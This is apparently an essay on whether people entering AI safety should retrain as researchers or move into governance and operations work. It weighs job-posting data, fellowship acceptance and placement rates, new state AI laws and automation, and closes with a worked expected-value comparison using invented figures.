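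Governance jobs are more tied to place than many research jobs. Zurek noted that people who work on US policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and that EU work probably means Brussels. Some public posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and others require a degree in law or policy. A British official who knows Whitehall well may be a strong candidate in London but not in Washington. A shortage of candidates in one capital therefore does little for the job prospects of most people elsewhere.

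Government hiring is also slow. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises a private discussion that CSET hosted in August 2024 about the US government as an employer. The participants quickly agreed that agencies needed programme managers, strategists and policy analysts who understand AI, as well as engineers. They said that many technologists were eager to join, but that hiring took so long that a lot of them dropped out. One participant estimated that agencies failed to identify a fifth of the AI talent they already employed.

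Agencies sometimes hire technical staff at the top of the ordinary pay scale to compete with companies, which leaves little room for promotion. New recruits may arrive with a vague instruction to "do AI" and end up on general IT work. Some participants suggested letting people move in and out of the private sector without losing their clearance. Others praised fellowships that bring people into government in groups, because nearly everyone in some of those programmes had stayed beyond the first term.

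The discussion took place under President Biden and was mostly about agencies' own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence about jobs that reduce large-scale risks. But if slow hiring was the main obstacle, more applicants would have helped little. Someone already in government has an advantage because she may be able to move to an AI team without applying from outside. Karnofsky's advice to ask senior people how long it takes to advance seems particularly useful for technical recruits.

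### Jobs created by state laws

New laws are creating governance work with deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, to publish safety frameworks, register with the state, file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Each company will need people to write these documents and make sure that engineers follow them, and the state will need people to read them.

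Most of the state's work falls to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It handles registration and incident reports, can make rules, and will publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September, seven weeks before registration opened (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company.

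New York's attorney general announced a second team on 17 November to enforce the act and other AI laws. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, had been a special counsel elsewhere in the attorney general's office. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the unit was still hiring about six weeks before the law was due to take effect. Both leaders have a legal background, and neither appears to have needed a career in machine learning. The unit must also give technical help to other investigators, so some later recruits may need such a career. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied to either office or how long their posts stay open.

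Evidence from across the states suggests that money is part of the problem. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) cites a November report by the association of state chief information officers. At least 46 states had named someone to direct their AI work, but 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. An official with no budget can be badly short of staff and still be unable to hire. New York has partly avoided this by making large developers pay for their own oversight.

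California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in 2026. In September the state added laws that set up a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom described these organisations as having enough technical expertise to review models objectively for safety risks. He also told officials to speed up the new system.

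The shortage of technical people probably matters most in auditing. In 2024, before California began to certify auditing organisations, Reuel and colleagues called the small number able to test and audit independently a primary challenge. An auditing firm also needs people to manage projects, write reports and guard against conflicts of interest, so it could employ programme managers as well as researchers. For companies, the evidence of demand is indirect. GovAI reported a growing number of requests for expert advice from institutions, including AI companies writing their safety policies, and planned research on how companies can comply with the laws of California, New York and the EU.

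Some of this work may move or disappear. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft bill in Congress would override state rules and authorise $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If it passed, jobs for compliance lawyers might move from state capitals such as Albany to Washington.

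## The case for retraining, and how to compare the options

The case for retraining is that employers still ask for research skills more than any others, and that good researchers are scarce, even if good managers and experienced officials are too. A research fellowship is probably the clearest way to earn trust and contacts in the field, even for people who later manage programmes or advise governments. Technical knowledge is also useful in many jobs outside research, such as auditing AI developers.

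### What employers advertise for

The largest count of vacancies covers 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with the main skills it calls for, often more than one. The research tag appeared on 43% of postings, policy on 24.4%, software engineering on 20.7% and information security on 18.7%. The operations tag appeared on 19.2%, but it also covered strategy jobs until mid-2024, and a rough correction for this lowers its share to about 15%.

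The research tag covers more than machine learning. About a quarter of the research postings were also tagged as policy, so some were for people who study laws and institutions. The mix of roles also depends on the employer. At the large AI companies, nearly half of the 645 postings were for information security and only 42 were for operations, so a programme manager would find few openings there in her own field.

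Leadership postings emphasise very different skills. Of 349 postings with titles such as head, director or chief, 52.4% were tagged for management and only 8.6% for research. This seems to weaken the case for training future leaders as researchers, though the tags record only the most important skills, and an employer may expect a director to understand the research without tagging it. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* makes the related complaint that non-research jobs tend to go to former researchers. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek also believed that many leaders of the field's non-profits are or were researchers, though she had no statistics.

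The count leaves out jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior ones. One posting can lead to several hires, and an employer may advertise the same job twice. The count also depends on which jobs 80,000 Hours chose to list.

Job postings measure demand for workers, but not how scarce those workers are. Research appeared in the postings about three times as often as management, but managers would still be scarcer if each research post drew thirty good applicants and each management post drew two. The count doesn't include data on applicants or on how long jobs stayed open.

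### Why good researchers are still scarce

The interviews MATS Research held in late 2025 give a better idea of which researchers are missing. Technical employers wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. The hardest quality to find was "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Because supervisors were so scarce, employers favoured people who already had it.

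This is discouraging for someone fresh from a bootcamp. But the shortage of supervisors will ease only if some of today's juniors become good enough to supervise others, and a person with a talent for research could be valuable for that reason alone. Some fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for, according to Zurek. An extra applicant who meets the standard at one of these fellowships doesn't displace anyone.

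Retraining prepares people for only some of the technical jobs. The interviewees said AI companies separate research on new safety methods from the work of building those methods into products. The product work calls for senior engineers, and companies mostly fill those jobs from their own staff. Bootcamp-style training still matters, but employers also want people who can navigate a large existing codebase, a skill few courses teach.

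### Fellowships as a source of trust

Employers told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. A fellowship gives a mentor months to watch someone work, although some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

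MATS alumni seem to value the credentials and connections they gained about as much as the teaching. In a 2025 survey of 123 former fellows, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

Some people who train as researchers go on to lead organisations or programmes. Bergal (2026), who funds field-building at Coefficient Giving, collected career histories for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Ryan Kidd joined an early MATS cohort as a researcher, sent an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, and now helps lead it. Marius Hobbhahn paused his PhD to do MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. But Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided research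 wasn't for her, and later founded The Curve, a conference on AI. Her experience of running events seems to have mattered more than her semester of study.

Bergal chose people whose work she considers important, so we can't tell from their histories how often a research fellowship leads to leadership. She also thinks many people joining large technical and policy organisations would do more good by starting a field-building organisation or joining one early. But this advice is for people good enough for those technical and policy jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed that the field needs more field-building and added that active researchers should spend more time on it.

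The argument from trust was stronger when nearly all fellowships were for researchers. MATS now has seven tracks, including policy and governance as well as founding and field-building. It gives its standard tests of research taste and technical skill only to applicants for the empirical track, which is for people who run experiments on models. So a programme manager may be able to get a mentor, contacts and a reference without first learning machine learning.

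### The odds of getting in and finding a job

Zurek found acceptance rates below 3% at many research fellowships, and Pivotal, which runs one in London, reports a rate of around 3%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026) gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, or roughly 5%.

*Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* points out that an individual applicant's chance differs from the average. For example, *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes a recent graduate in mathematics and computing who got into a group run by OpenAI's safety team with no machine learning on their CV. Eight of the nine MATS groups they applied to had rejected them, as had two other fellowships. But this applicant had been a lead author on three papers and was doing a software internship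 at a large technology company. Very few people without a technical background could offer anything similar.

Anthropic is open to the same sort of person. More than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The fellowship does not require a PhD or earlier machine learning experience, and people from physics and mathematics have succeeded in it, which fits Karnofsky's remark that physicists had switched quickly. But it does look for a strong technical background, so it offers little to a programme manager who last studied mathematics at school.

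Luck also plays a large part in admission. According to the unsigned analysis, what applicants submitted explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well fellows then did. One rejection is therefore weak evidence of a person's ability, and months of practice for the test may help someone get a place without making them a better researcher.

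Most of those who do get in stay. MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and more recently gave a figure of 75% for those who finished before 2026. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also found about 80% across nine fellowships, including some in governance and journalism. But Clay used LinkedIn profiles and no formal definition of AI safety work, and warned that the result was only a rough guide. Only 46% of alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered the survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), and 78% of those who answered were doing alignment research.

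These figures reflect a large selection effect. MATS picks the most promising few per cent of its applicants, and many of them would probably have found work in the field anyway. The placement rate therefore doesn't measure how much the programme added, and it shows even less about people who take a course and never get a fellowship. Someone deciding whether to retrain belongs to that wider group, and there seem to be no public figures for it.

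Some retrained people also end up building more capable AI, which could offset part of the good that others do. In a discussion of Bergal's post, a commenter from MATS said its alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in his data worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

### What automation changes

AI may do much of the work that newcomers are now training for. Technical employers told MATS Research that AI agents were starting to build whole software features, and that senior engineers got far more out of them than juniors did. Senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed, while juniors often accept code that someone then has to rewrite. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with judgement, research taste and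 the ability to direct AI systems. Someone who starts 18 months of retraining now would finish in mid-2028, when that change may be well under way.

The empirical research that bootcamps teach may also be among the easiest to automate. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people are fairly good at judging empirical work, which tests ideas by experiment, and much worse at judging conceptual work, which relies mostly on reasoning. Experiments are therefore easier to delegate to an AI system than decisions about which problems matter, because people can check them more easily.

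One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of the people who took up AI safety in the following year would always lag behind AI systems at research. Another replied that able newcomers would use the same systems to improve. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that beginners can learn much faster with AI than they could four years earlier. These views could be compatible, since AI may shorten the training but also reduce the number of junior jobs available afterwards, while making researchers with excellent judgement more productive.

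Operations staff can't assume that their jobs are safe from automation. AI agents are well suited to scheduling, expense claims, routine correspondence and first drafts of contracts. Automation has already begun in fellowship selection. In spring 2026 Zurek heard that programme staff were very sceptical of letting language models review applications, except perhaps to reject obvious mismatches. Yet for its summer 2026 cohort, according to the unsigned analysis, MATS used a language model to screen out weak applicants and score the remaining applicants' materials, though mentors still made the final rankings.

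The April 2026 argument for generalists was that AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work. That is plausible, but there is little public evidence on how much administrative work AI safety organisations have already handed over to AI. Operations tasks that depend on trust and judgement, such as choosing whom to hire or settling a dispute between colleagues, seem most likely to last. A programme manager who spends most of her week on forms has as much reason to worry about automation as a junior engineer.

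### A worked comparison

A simple formula helps to show how these considerations combine:

V = p × (c − c′) × (T − t)

Here *V* is the difference a person can expect to make, *p* is her chance of getting the job, *c* is what she would contribute in a year, and *c′* is what would get done in that year without her, usually by someone else in the job. *T* is the number of years in which the work can still make a difference, and *t* is the number she spends preparing. All the numbers below are invented, and *T* is six years throughout.

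| Invented case | p | c | c′ | t | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager retrains for research | 0.05 | 10 | 7 | 1.5 | 0.675 |
| Programme manager goes into operations | 0.2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Physicist retrains for research | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
| Operations, with a strong runner-up | 0.2 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The first two rows assume that a year of research is worth 10 and a year of operations is worth 6. Operations is still almost five times better for the programme manager, mainly because she is four times as likely to get an operations job as a research job. The gap between her and her replacement is three in both cases. Retraining would be equally good if she had about a one in four chance of getting a research job.

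For the physicist, the comparison favours retraining instead. She is six times as likely as the programme manager to succeed in research, and she has a larger advantage over the person who would otherwise be hired. Retraining is worth twice as much for her as operations work is for the programme manager.

The last row also reverses the result. If the next candidate for the operations job is nearly as good, the programme manager adds only half a unit a year, and research becomes slightly the better bet despite her poor odds there. This could happen while she is still preparing if the shortage eases, as the one in 2018 did.

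The formula gives a failed attempt no value, which understates the value of retraining. Suppose the programme manager fails to get a research job but has learned enough about the field to apply for operations at once, with the same one in five chance. That adds 0.95 × 0.2 × 3 × 4.5, or about 2.57, and brings retraining to 3.24, close to the direct route's 3.3. If the fellowship contacts also improved her odds in operations, retraining could score higher. A full comparison would also have to count further attempts on the direct route, since someone who fails to get an operations job after six months still has more than five years left.

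Shorter timelines favour whichever option takes less preparation. With three years left, retraining loses two thirds of its value for the programme manager, and operations loses a little over half. Retraining is still the better option for the physicist, but with only two years left, operations would be better, based on the figures in the second row.

### Which numbers the evidence can supply

Preparation time is the easiest to estimate. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises allowing about a year for learning and job hunting, depending on background. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Neither estimate is specific to people who start without programming or mathematics, and they will probably need longer.

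Experts disagree widely about *T*. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours told Zershaaneh Qureshi that people should take seriously the possibility of automated AI research within a few years. He set out three timelines for when AI might outperform people at most tasks, ranging from a couple of years to a few decades. Given this range, it makes sense to try more than one value of *T* and see whether the choice changes.

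One could estimate *p* by multiplying the roughly 5% of applicants who got into MATS in summer 2026 by the 75% of alumni who work in the field, which gives about 4%. But that figure averages over physicists and people who have never written a program, and many applicants try for several fellowships or find jobs without one. The 670 applications for one special-projects post are no better a guide to her odds in operations, since a job-seeker can apply for dozens of posts. She would learn more about her own chances from a short course, a small project or an honest opinion from someone who hires.

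The evidence on *c′* is thin and comes mostly from employers. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, and since applications predict performance poorly, some of them were probably as good as those who got offers. That points to a high *c′* for a borderline applicant. Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually go unspent. That would make *c′* very low, but the claim comes from a recruitment post. A candidate can ask an employer how long a vacancy has been open and what will happen if nobody suitable applies.

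Nobody has measured *c* in a way that would let us compare a year of research with a year of management. Researchers at least publish papers, though a paper may make no difference to how companies build AI. A good manager contributes mostly through what her colleagues get done, and even her employer may not know how much of that to credit to her.
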